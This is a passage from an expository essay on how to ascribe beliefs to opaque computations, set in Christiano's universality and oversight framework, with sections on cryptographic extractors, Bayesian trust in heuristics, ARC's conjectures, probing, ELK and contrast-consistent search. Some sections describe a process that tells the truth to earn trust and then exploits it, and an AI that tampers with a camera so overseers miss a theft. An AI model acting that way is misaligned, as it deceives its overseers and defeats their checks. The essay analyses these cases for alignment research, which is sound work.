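4. The verifier checks that 2ʳ and 18 × 16ᶜ leave the same remainder when divided by 23.

| Challenge *c* | Response *r* | Remainder of 2ʳ | Remainder of 18 × 16ᶜ |
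|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

In an ordinary conversation, the verifier sends only one challenge for each commitment. The extractor sends 3, receives 7, rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent 18, sends 5, and receives 4. It now has two equations modulo 11:

7 = *k* + 3*x* and 4 = *k* + 5*x*.

Subtracting one from the other removes *k*, so *x* = (7 − 4)/(3 − 5) = 3/(−2). Modulo 11, −2 is the same as 9, and 9 × 4 = 36 leaves remainder 3, so *x* = 4.

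A single conversation wouldn't be enough, because anyone can fake one. A forger who chooses the challenge 3 and the response 7 in advance can work out that the commitment must be 18. This trick succeeds against a real verifier only if the forger guesses the challenge, which happens one time in eleven. Bellare and Goldreich call such a probability the *knowledge error*, κ. If the prover convinces the verifier with probability *p* greater than κ, they require the extractor to output the secret within an expected number of steps of at most

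|*x*|ᶜ / (*p* − κ),

where |*x*| now stands for the length of the public input and *c* for a fixed constant. In the example, 1/(*p* − κ) is 1.1 for a prover that always succeeds and 110 for one that succeeds one time in ten. So an extractor may need a hundred times as long with a prover that does only slightly better than guessing.

This definition does not depend on how the prover stores the secret, so the number 4 need not appear anywhere in its memory. A lookup table of the prover's responses to all eleven challenges after the commitment 18 also counts as knowing the secret, because two rows are enough to compute it. A table with only the row for the challenge 3 does not count, because one row is not enough. An interpreter who looked only for internal reasoning found nothing in Hubinger's lookup table, but an extractor doesn't need to find any reasoning.

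### Using an extractor to ascribe beliefs

One could try to define a reasonable ascription in the same way, by saying that C believes whatever an interpreter with limited computing power can extract from C but could not work out without C. None of the works discussed here proposes this. *Towards formalizing universality* does not mention extractors, and Christiano says there that his procedures are not meant to be efficient. Limiting the interpreter's computing power would therefore change his definition, and the change would have to be justified by whether it gives sensible results.

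One obstacle is that a prover is trying to convince someone. Bellare and Goldreich's definition is meant to capture only the knowledge the prover demonstrates in the interaction. It requires nothing of the extractor if the prover stays silent, so a failed extraction does not show that the prover is ignorant. An overseer may be more worried about knowledge a machine does not display, like the unused model of human psychology in Flint's vacuum cleaner.

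For that purpose the interpreter would need access to C's program and memory. Feige, Fiat and Shamir gave their extractor the prover's program and its private input. According to Bellare and Goldreich, the three claimed that it made no sense to analyse the program except by running it, and their own extractors only ran it. That may be true of provers in general, since a programmer can make a prover hard to read. But Christiano's procedures include ascribing beliefs to parts of a program, and an interpreter who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot do that.

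Cryptographic secrets are also unusually easy to check. Anyone can confirm that 4 is correct by raising 2 to the fourth power. If an interpreter extracts from the image labeller the belief that the dog in the picture is about to bark, no similar calculation will confirm it. One can still define the interpreter's score as the share of its answers that are true, but often nobody will be able to calculate it.

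### How large should the budget be?

If the computing limit is high enough, the interpreter no longer needs C. For the numbers near 113,327, it can get every answer right by dividing by the 66 odd primes up to 331. The working tester then does no better than a rock, so under the test it would have no beliefs about primes. The toy version of Schnorr's protocol has the same flaw, since anyone can find the secret by writing out 2, 4, 8, 16. In real use, the numbers are so large that nobody knows a feasible way to find it.

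Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest efficiently solvable problems. They wanted to count a problem as hardest if a program could use its solutions to solve every other problem in the class. If any efficient program is allowed, every problem qualifies, because the program can solve the others without those solutions. Aaronson explains that the remedy is to make this program too weak to solve the problems by itself, for example by allowing it very little memory. Likewise, he argues, anyone who claims that the waterfall plays chess must give the translation in a model of computation too weak to play chess by itself.

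It can be hard to know how tightly to limit the interpreter's computing. If a number *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves remainder 1, and very few composite numbers pass this test. For numbers near 113,327, the test takes about sixteen squarings, each followed by a division. An interpreter who knows this method needs a budget of about sixteen divisions, not 66, to do almost as well as the tester. To show that C contributes, one has to show that no method within the budget, including methods nobody has discovered, does as well without it, and complexity theorists can rarely prove such things.

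#### Matching the budget to A

Dominance gives a reason for choosing one budget over another, because an interpreter's own work makes C harder to dominate only if A cannot repeat it. Suppose C takes a million steps and A has three million. A can run C and have two million steps left. If every interpreter must stay within two million steps, A has enough computing power to build any one of their tables. Some of the beliefs may still come from the interpreter, as with the program that only checked for divisibility by 3, but this does no harm because A could have worked them out as well.

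So a limit on the interpreter's computing can make dominance achievable even without the comparison with a stand-in. It doesn't guarantee dominance, because A must still find the right translation among a vast number of candidates within its own budget.

The cryptographic definition is much too generous for this purpose because it allows a number of steps up to any fixed power of the input's length. If interpreters of C could use the square of C's running time, they would have a trillion steps, over 300,000 times as many as A. Christiano wants A to be only slightly more powerful than C, perhaps by a constant factor, so the interpreter's limit must be equally tight.

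But small factors depend on details that seem irrelevant to what a program believes. Aaronson notes that the exact time needed to solve a problem can depend on whether the machine has one memory tape or two. For example, checking whether a long string reads the same backwards takes time roughly proportional to its length with two tapes, but to the square of its length with one. Theorists usually ignore such differences and ask only whether the time grows as a power of the problem's size or exponentially. But these differences matter to an ascription rule that tightly limits the interpreter's computing, so whether a program has a belief might depend on the kind of computer it runs on.

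#### Who pays for running C?

How one counts the interpreter's use of C also matters. Bellare and Goldreich count each message to the prover as one step, however long the prover takes to respond, which lets them describe the knowledge of provers with unlimited computing power. In the definition by Feige, Fiat and Shamir, the time the prover takes counts toward the extractor's running time.

The choice matters for the chess program that values a pawn at 3 tempi, because the interpreter may need to see its moves in thousands of positions. If each run counts as one step, the interpreter can stay within its limit, but A would have to match an interpretation based on thousands of runs when it has enough computing for only three. If the computing used in every run counts toward the limit, the belief about pawns takes too much computing to be included, although Christiano wants to include it. One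 could take C to be the program's play in all those positions together, which would allow A more computing, but somebody would then have to decide how many positions to include.

A limit on the interpreter's computing can apply to its expected running time or to every run. Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, points out that his definition with Bellare relies on the extractor's expected running time, and offers a stricter version that limits every run. An interpreter that usually finishes in a thousand steps, but needs a billion one time in a million, has an expected running time of about two thousand steps. An A with a strict limit of ten thousand steps could match that interpreter almost always, but not when it needs a billion steps.

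### Why one question is not enough

For any yes-or-no question, such as whether P equals NP, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. Both programs fit into the smallest budget, so the best interpreter always answers correctly without help from C. The comparison would then show that no computation helps answer any single yes-or-no question.

The cryptographic definition avoids this because the same extractor must work for every public key. A program that always prints 4 gives the right secret for the key 16 but fails for the key 8, whose secret is 3. The comparison with a stand-in also needs a large family of questions, as in the example with odd numbers near 113,327. Aaronson recommends treating knowledge in general this way, and suggests that knowing an answer mostly means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable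 time.

He illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by calculating 40² − 3². Far fewer could quickly name the prime factors of 1591, though the answer expresses the same fact. The puzzle disappears if the two questions belong to different families, because factoring is much harder than multiplying. An interpreter may therefore give C credit for a question put one way but not another. It can check the multiplication without help, but a program that factors numbers would save it a great deal of work.

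The difficulty is that every question belongs to many families. Aaronson's example is the question of whether 432,150 is composite. Such questions are hard for a person to answer for large numbers in general, but trivial for large numbers that end in 0. He answers that a person knows 432,150 is composite if they have a fast method for some family of questions and recognise that this question belongs to it.

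This works for people, but it lets the interpreter exploit the choice of which family of questions to ask. Suppose a program prints 1 for exactly ten numbers, which its author picked at random and which all happen to be prime. If the family asks whether each of those ten numbers and ten composites of similar size is prime, the program answers every question correctly. An interpreter with a small computing budget could not do the same with a rock in place of the program, unless the interpreter contained its own list of the primes. If the family instead covers all odd numbers near 113,327, the program contributes almost nothing. A rule against gerrymandered ascriptions would therefore also have to exclude families of questions chosen to suit the program.

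The image labeller from Christiano's post has a natural family, the pictures on which the search might have tested it. For a computation that happens only once, such as a long deliberation about a single decision, somebody has to invent the other members of the family. Standard chess raises a related problem. Theorists can explain why nobody plays perfectly on boards of every size: the work grows exponentially with the size of the board. But perfect play on an ordinary board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, a fixed number, so strictly the theory doesn't apply to it. Aaronson replies that such results usually hold in practice at realistic sizes. That is reasonable for explaining why chess is hard, but deciding whether a particular A dominates a particular C requires actual numbers of steps.

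### Beliefs that are expensive to translate

A strict limit on the interpreter's computing can also exclude beliefs that took C a lot of computation to reach. If a program simulates a room atom by atom, the interpreter may reach its limit before it identifies a person in the room. By this rule, the program would then have no beliefs about people, and A could dominate it without knowing anything the simulation implied about them.

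Aaronson mentions *fully homomorphic encryption*, a class of methods first announced in 2009 that lets a computer carry out any computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The output looks like gibberish to whoever ran the computation, but someone with the key can read it. He asks what this implies for debates about the meaning of computations, but leaves the question to others.

Suppose C receives encrypted numbers, tests whether they are prime, and outputs encrypted verdicts. An interpreter that contains the key can decrypt the verdicts in a few steps and get every answer right. If a rock replaced C, the interpreter could still decrypt the numbers, but it would have to test them itself. C therefore contributes to the answers, and under the test, C counts as knowing which of the hidden numbers are prime. A is only slightly more powerful than C and lacks the key. To match this interpreter,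 A would have to break the encryption, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

If the rule instead forbids interpreters from containing keys, C has no beliefs about the hidden numbers. A can then dominate C without knowing any of the verdicts, even though whoever holds the key can read and act on them, a situation an overseer wants to avoid.

One could also give A the key, since A already receives hints in the practical version of the proposal. But the key belongs to the interpreter, not to C, and another interpreter might need a different one. A would therefore have to receive the private data of every interpreter it competes with, and that data could include a list of answers. Limiting the data's length would exclude long lists, but a short list of valuable answers could easily fit in the few hundred or few thousand digits that a key takes up.

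## Can a reasoner recover the beliefs in a heuristic that works for unknown reasons?

An overseer that cannot translate what an opaque program has worked out might hope to ignore it. Suppose C uses a heuristic that the observer sees no reason to trust. C's answers may be excellent, but the observer does not expect them to be, so it sides with A whatever it learns about C. This means A dominates C without knowing anything that C knows. If the observer does trust the heuristic, A can presumably use it too. Christiano admits in *Towards formalizing universality* that his requirement may therefore seem almost vacuous.

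He answers that a good record is a reason to trust a heuristic nobody understands, as with the image labeller. If C finds a program *f* that correctly answers a set of old questions and then runs it on new ones, the observer would prefer *f*'s answers to those of an A that ignored *f*.

A can account for *f*'s answers by running *f* and repeating its output. In a discussion of informed oversight, Christiano allows a universal reasoner to use an intuition "because it works". The problem is harder when the process that produces the answers also implies other things that nobody can check. His example is Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who reached many of his results by sudden insight. Colleagues might trust his intuition about one theorem after checking a proof, while the same intuition suggested further facts that they could not verify. A universal reasoner has to take account of those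 facts too. By contrast, Christiano thinks that linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't.

He considered limiting the definition to computations that search for a program and then run it. He kept it general partly because the same kind of selection can happen inside a larger process, as when useful ideas spread through a large group of people.

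### Deduction from tested axioms

Christiano then looks for programs *f* that would be hard to dominate when HCH, the idealised tree of humans, plays the role of A. In the easiest case, *f* makes a few deductions from some axioms and the facts in a question. The axioms might include the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Asked whether Bob has a strong hand, *f* might deduce from a twitch that he is bluffing, and answer no. One can ascribe to C every statement in this chain of deductions, including the claim that Bob is lying.

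HCH can recover these beliefs if it can see the old questions and their answers. It follows *f*'s deductions on the old questions, works out how probable the axioms make the known answers, and updates its confidence in the axioms. It can then apply the axioms to the new question and reach every conclusion that *f* reached.

For example, suppose the axioms imply that *f* should be right 90% of the time, and it was right on 54 of 60 old yes-or-no questions. If the axioms were worthless, each answer would have had an even chance of being right. The record is about 3.9 billion times as probable if the axioms are true than if they are worthless. Someone who had given the axioms a one-in-a-million chance, perhaps because the search tried many sets of axioms, should now favour them by about 3,900 to 1.

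The argument fails if HCH can't access the data. HCH could still follow each deduction, but it would have no reason to believe the axioms, whereas an observer who knew about the search would have one. This is one reason Christiano's practical versions let the overseer or the debaters refer to individual training examples.

The record is also evidence only for the axioms that affected it. If *f* contains an axiom about how Bob behaves at weddings, and no old question depended on that axiom, neither the observer nor HCH has any reason to believe it. HCH can ignore it and still dominate C.

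### A simulation of a room

In the next case, *f* uses a model of physics to predict what will happen and takes its answer from the result. The simulated room with Alice and Bob is an extreme form of this case. HCH can learn that the model is accurate the same way it learned the axioms, but it could know where every atom will be without knowing that Alice is about to leave.

HCH therefore needs a *bridging hypothesis*, a proposed translation from the program's internal states to facts about the world. For example, a certain cluster of atoms might correspond to Alice, and a certain pattern of moving air to the word "goodbye". Christiano describes two kinds of evidence that could support such a translation. The translation may explain further facts about people, such as the words Alice is known to have said in an earlier conversation. It may also make the simulation obey constraints that people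 already know, so a translation that puts Alice in two corners of the room at once is probably wrong.

A translation that relabelled the atoms at every moment, as in Putnam's rock example, would take so much information to describe that its prior probability would be tiny.

A still has to find the right translation. Christiano hopes that this is not much harder than C's original search. If *f* answers questions about people by simulating atoms, it must already contain some way of relating atoms to people. A's computing power limits how much harder the search can be. Suppose C found *f* by trying every program up to 40 bits long, and A has three times C's computing power. After repeating C's search, A has enough left for twice as much computation as C used. If testing a translation takes as much computation as testing a program, A can try every translation up to 41 bits long, but not every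 one up to 42 bits.

*f* may also contain too little of the translation to help much. If the old questions were all about where Alice would be standing, *f* has to find her body among the atoms but doesn't have to recognise her words. An interpreter who knows how air carries speech could still read those words from the simulation, but A would have to discover that part of the translation for itself.

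### A heuristic that fills in a matrix

After deduction and physical models, which people already understand, Christiano considers a deliberately alien method that always makes the same kind of forecast, such as whether the stock market will go up today. The program fills in a square matrix of numbers, with one row and one column for each of the properties X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on. Each property is 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and X(0) is the property to forecast.

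The entry in row *i* and column *j* is supposed to be the probability that X(*i*) and X(*j*) both hold. The diagonal entry for a property is then simply its own probability. The program knows nothing about these probabilities except certain rules they must obey:

- If the context implies that X(*i*) is true, the probability that X(*i*) and X(*j*) both hold equals the probability of X(*j*).
- If X(*i*) and X(*j*) together imply X(*k*), then X(*i*) and X(*k*) are at least as likely to hold together as X(*i*) and X(*j*).
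- If one multiplies each property by any fixed number, adds up the results and squares the total, the expected value cannot be negative. A matrix that meets this condition is *positive semidefinite*.

Many matrices obey the rules. The program chooses the one with the largest determinant and outputs the probability of X(0). The determinant is a single number calculated from all the entries. For a matrix with rows (*p*, *q*) and (*r*, *s*), it is *ps* − *qr*.

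#### Working it by hand

Suppose X(0) is "the river will flood tonight" and X(1) is "it is winter", to which the program assigns probability 1. Let *a* be the probability of a flood. The probability that the river floods and it is winter is also *a*, so the rows of the matrix are (*a*, *a*) and (*a*, 1). The determinant is *a* − *a*² = *a*(1 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is 1/2, so with no useful information the program assigns probability 1/2 to a flood.

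Now add X(2), "it will rain tonight", with probability *b*, and suppose that the river never floods without rain. The probability of both a flood and rain is then *a*.

| | X(0), flood | X(1), winter | X(2), rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(0), flood | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| X(1), winter | *a* | 1 | *b* |
| X(2), rain | *a* | *b* | *b* |

The determinant of this matrix is *a*(*b* − *a*)(1 − *b*). Its three factors are the probabilities of a flood, of rain without a flood, and of a dry night. They add up to 1, and a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. So each is 1/3, which makes *a* = 1/3 and *b* = 2/3.

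The program now gives a flood a probability of 1/3, down from 1/2. Its matrix also gives rain a probability of 2/3, which the program never outputs. If rain had no connection with floods, the matrix with the largest determinant would give each a probability of 1/2 and both together a probability of 1/4.

#### Finding out what the unreported number means

Recovering the belief about rain is a small example of the ascription problem. The program may never use the word "rain." Someone inspecting it would find the number 2/3 beside a property that X(0) implies, but "the river will rise tonight" would fit that description equally well.

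A cannot dominate the matrix if it ignores the number. Suppose the observer knows that X(2) stands for rain and has good reason to trust the whole matrix. If A reports a 0.4 chance of rain, the observer will still raise their estimate to about 2/3 after learning what the matrix contains. A therefore fails the test for dominance, even if it repeats the flood forecast exactly.

The program's behaviour on other nights can help show what X(2) stands for. On some nights, the question may come with a report that it is already raining, and the program then treats X(2) as certain. This makes the row for rain identical to the row for winter, so the determinant is zero whatever *a* is. If the program leaves out the duplicate row, it has two properties again, and its flood forecast rises to 1/2. If it treats X(2) as certain exactly when the report mentions rain, and not when the report says only that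 the river has risen, then X(2) probably stands for rain.

The flood record can even support the unreported figure. Suppose the river floods on a third of the nights without a report, on half of the nights with reported rain, and never on dry nights. If reported rain is typical of rain in general, it must rain on about two thirds of the nights without a report, since half of 2/3 is 1/3. Someone who knows what X(2) means can therefore test the program's belief about rain using floods alone, even though nobody has ever checked that belief.

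#### One explanation for two facts

In his general argument, Christiano imagines a careful Bayesian reasoner who soon accepts that "the predictions of *f* are good" because this explains *f*'s record. But *f* is complicated, so the claim has a low prior, and the Bayesian has reason to look for a simpler explanation. The right bridging hypothesis can supply one by showing that the seemingly arbitrary rules the program imposes on its matrix are true of floods and rain.

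The Bayesian can then choose between two explanations of the program's success. The first, about the program, is that imposing the rules that hold for floods and rain and maximising the determinant produces a matrix that makes good predictions. The second, about the world, is that the true probabilities of floods and rain tend to form a matrix with a high determinant. The second explains both why the program obeys those rules and why maximising the determinant leads to good forecasts, while the first needs a separate claim for each. Christiano hopes that a single explanation will usually be simpler, so the Bayesian will favour it and come to trust the whole matrix.

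The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to state it. If the separate claims take 20 more bits to state than the single explanation, the Bayesian will favour the single explanation by about a million to one.

Christiano wants the single explanation to win exactly when people would, on reflection, believe that the matrix describes reality. But a program can forecast well by coincidence. Suppose the river floods on only a quarter of nights. The search could improve the program by adding a row for X(3), a property that X(2) implies. The determinant then has four factors, and the program assigns probabilities of 1/4 to floods, 1/2 to rain and 3/4 to X(3). The flood forecast is now correct, but X(3) may not stand for anything. The search may have kept that row only because it lowers the flood forecast to 1/4.

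In that case, the Bayesian should trust the flood forecast and believe nothing about X(3). It will probably do so if no simple reading of X(3) fits. But if a short, false reading happens to fit, the Bayesian may accept it and might never discover the mistake from the flood record.

#### Could A learn why the heuristic works?

A might trust the matrix because of a mathematical argument, without learning from the record. Christiano chose this example partly because there is a kind of argument for it. In *Semidefinite relaxations for approximate inference on graphs with cycles*, Wainwright and Jordan study a close relative of the method, which estimates probabilities in networks of interacting variables when exact calculation would take too long. Among all distributions with the same variances and correlations, the bell-shaped Gaussian has the greatest entropy, and its entropy rises with the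 logarithm of a determinant. Maximising the determinant is therefore a rough way to choose the most uncertain beliefs that fit what one knows.

Wainwright and Jordan tested their method on networks of 16 variables, small enough to calculate the exact probabilities for comparison. Across twelve conditions, its median error ranged from 0.010 to 0.041, and its largest error in any trial was 0.13. The sum-product algorithm, a widely used alternative, had median errors from 0.003 to 0.550 and did better in only three conditions. The comparison left out trials in which sum-product did not converge. The evidence that the method's estimated probabilities are close to the true ones comes from these experiments, because their theorem guarantees only an upper bound on a different quantity.

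Christiano does not think a universal reasoner can rely on such arguments. Finding the argument may be much harder than finding the heuristic, and a version that people could follow might be much longer than the heuristic. He also doubts that every good strategy has a clean argument in its favour. So he wants A to infer from a method's success that it works, as A would have to if no argument existed.

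### A reasoner that designs another reasoner

Sometimes there is no track record to learn from. People often trust code they have written after modest testing because they have a reason to think it will work. A trained agent might likewise start with strategies that did well in training, then use what it has learned to devise new ones and adopt them with little or no testing. In Christiano's last case, C contains a process *f* that designs a new reasoner, *g*.

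The observer trusts *g* because it trusts *f*, and *f* trusts *g*. If A already dominates *f*, it knows whatever reason *f* has for expecting *g* to work. Dominating *g* is then the original problem again, from a standpoint slightly better informed by what *f* knows. Christiano thinks A can probably solve it unless the original method relied heavily on details of the observer's beliefs. He is tentatively optimistic about this case and much more worried about computations that "just work" for unknown reasons.

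The argument depends on the observer having reason to trust *f* as a designer. If the search tested *f* only on flood forecasts, *f*'s record is weak evidence of whether it can judge a new forecasting program. The observer may then doubt *g* as well, which makes A's task easier.

The problem gets harder if *g* designs another reasoner, which designs another, and so on. Christiano doesn't say how A's computing needs would grow. If each new reasoner tripled the extra computing A needed relative to C, ten of them would multiply it by 59,049, far more than the modest advantage he wants A to have.

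### Checking an intuition is easier than having it

Alex Zhu, in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, questions whether HCH could match an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. When he heard a puzzle about house numbers, he immediately knew that the answer was a continued fraction and gave one that solved the whole class of such problems. Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning can verify such results, but sees no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

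A commenter guessed that HCH would have to work out how the theorem prover operates and then reason in the same way, which seemed possible but perhaps slow. Christiano assumes that A needs only some fixed multiple of C's compute budget. The commenter thought the compute needed to understand an opaque algorithm could easily grow faster than the algorithm's own budget, perhaps faster than any fixed power of it, because HCH might first have to develop a new theory of why the algorithm works.

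Christiano's Bayesian argument partly answers this, since it lets A trust a method without such a theory. A can run the theorem prover and learn from its record that its conjectures tend to be true. But if the prover's internal states also represent facts it never outputs, A still has to translate those states, and the commenter's worry about the resources required applies there too.

Another reader suggested a weaker requirement for one use of universality, that the overseer treat any computation it cannot understand within its budget as problematic. This is safer than trusting everything that works, but the overseer might then have to reject a theorem prover as good as Ramanujan.

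### Does every good heuristic have a short explanation?

Shimi raised a different doubt in his explanation of Christiano's proposal. He is sympathetic to the argument about opaque heuristics, but notes that it relies on the conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. He believes this conjecture. Christiano's argument requires a translation of the heuristic's internal states that is simpler than a list of all the rules they obey, since otherwise the Bayesian has no reason to prefer the translation. It does not require anyone to explain in human terms why the heuristic works.

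The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, has tried to state a related idea precisely. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* builds on mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, there ought to be some explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

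ARC's conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3*n* bits into a string of the same length and never turn two different strings into the same one. Some of these circuits never give an output ending in *n* zeros when the input ends in *n* zeros. If *n* is 10, about a million strings end in ten zeros, and a random shuffle of all the strings would send about a thousand of them to strings that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it sends none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. ARC conjectures that a single efficient program could recognise every circuit with this property, given a suitable hint no longer than some fixed power of the circuit's size. For 99% of random circuits, no hint should make the program accept.

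Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC thinks that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot settle it. One reader disagreed, holding that some things are simply true and that we shouldn't generally expect a simpler explanation.

Even if it is true, A might not be able to find the hint. People also might not be able to understand the explanations. That isn't a problem for ARC, which wants to use them in calculations about neural networks, but HCH consists of people, who would have to follow an explanation at least in small pieces. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a way to measure how good such an explanation is, which could help compare competing explanations of why a program works.

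The principle doesn't cover every coincidence. In a comment on ARC's conjecture, Jacob Hilton notes that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each should happen 1% of the time, about ten will happen, and they need no reason. Similarly, if somebody picks a file of coin tosses out of a million because it matches twenty known facts, the match needs no reason.

### A process that tells the truth to earn trust

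Christiano calls his discussion of the Bayesian "pretty speculative", and he lacks a suitable formal account of Bayesian reasoning, which is a serious gap. His Bayesian has to work within a budget, and he gives no exact rule for how it should assign probabilities to explanations it has not finished working out.

A track record also cannot by itself settle whether a process is reliable in cases A cannot check. In the discussion of informed oversight, Christiano suggested that A could trust a process because the general claim that it outputs true statements explains its past success. A rival claim, that it outputs true statements only in the cases A can check, also explains this success, so he added the condition that the general claim must have the higher prior. A commenter feared that A might still give the rival claim a probability of almost 50%, which would be dangerous for an overseer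 that had to make many such judgements.

Christiano asked where the 50% came from. Since both claims fit every checked case, their relative odds are still the prior odds. If the exception for unchecked cases takes ten more bits to state, A will favour the general claim by about 1,000 to 1. A is then unlikely to be wrong on any one judgement, but has about a 9% chance of being wrong at least once in a hundred independent ones.

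He did not think that a process that was merely unreliable in unchecked cases would probably be catastrophic. He was more concerned about a process with its own goals that tells the truth to earn trust and later exploits it. The search would keep such a process because its record is as good as an honest one's. Simplicity may not count against it either, since a short description of its goal might explain all its true statements without listing any exceptions.

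To dominate this process, A must know about its plan. If A only repeated the process's answers, it would fail the test, because an observer who learned that the process expected to gain from a false answer would stop believing that answer. The evidence has to come from inside the process, as it did with the belief about rain. A process waiting for an opportunity to give a false answer has to track whether anyone can check it, which an honest flood forecaster has no need to do. If A can find and translate the part that tracks this, it has a reason to distrust the process before the first false answer.

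## What have attempts to read beliefs from neural networks shown?

Researchers have tried to find and translate parts of this kind in trained networks, which are the practical case Christiano has in mind for C. Their usual tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many sentences, records its activations, labels each sentence or word with the fact of interest, and trains the probe to predict the labels. If the probe does well on new sentences, the network may have computed the fact, but this result doesn't prove it.

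### Probes that learn the answers themselves

The probe may have computed the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The network is then like the program that copies its input while the interpreter tests the copy for primality.

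"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a *control task* to detect when a probe has memorised answers instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo, a network that represents each word of a sentence as a list of numbers. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appeared. ELMo's training contained no information about the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

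| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums of the activations) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict the real tags about equally well. But the large nonlinear probe predicts random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real answers and 93.0% on random ones.

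Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a network seems to hold the information. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

A control task keeps the computation but replaces the questions with ones it cannot have answered, such as which tag a word was randomly assigned, unlike the waterfall comparison, which replaced the computation. This method assumes that the network doesn't help with the random task, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Its probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, but the paper's other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself. The network may have helped by making each word easy to identify, which is most of what the random task requires.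 *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a description of the labels can be for someone who already has the activations, much as Dennett measured patterns.

Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes with very clear results. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes identified whether a running count was odd or even with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance (50%).

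If a probe memorises parts of speech, a high score may not be evidence of what the network knows. This doesn't undermine Christiano's definition, because an A with the same labels could memorise them too.

### What the network knows and what a person would conclude

Training a probe requires labels, but an overseer most needs answers to questions that nobody can label. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor network forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences might look good only because they tamper with the camera. The predictor would have to take the tampering into account to forecast the footage correctly, so in some sense it "knows" about the tampering.

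The obvious remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. People can label simple cases in which they are sure what happened, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on the simple cases:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator searches those records for the diamond and reports where it is.
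- The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

If people label every training case correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers throughout training, so they get the same score. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it copies those mistakes. When the cameras miss a theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

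If A answered as the human simulator does, it would fail to dominate the predictor, because an observer who learned that the predictor's state placed the diamond in a robber's bag would stop believing A's reassurance that the diamond is safe. The human simulator's table accurately describes what a person would think, so adding it to the reasonable ascriptions does no harm. It is dangerous only if it replaces the direct translator's table.

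Rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes is one way to try to exclude the human simulator, but the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that would earn this reward without translating anything in the state. It uses the state as a source of random numbers. If the footage fits three different stories, it uses those numbers to pick one, so its answers still depend on the state.

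### Searching for beliefs without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to work without labels on language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features of a network would obey. In particular, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

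Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, starts with unlabelled questions such as "Are cats mammals?". It gives the network each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations. It subtracts the average of the "Yes" activations from each of them, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe that assigns a probability of truth to each version, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

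[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from making the first term zero by always outputting 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels were right 83.7% of the time. These averages cover five models and leave out a sixth, whose training had included most of the question sets.

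Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more mistakes. This did not work on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

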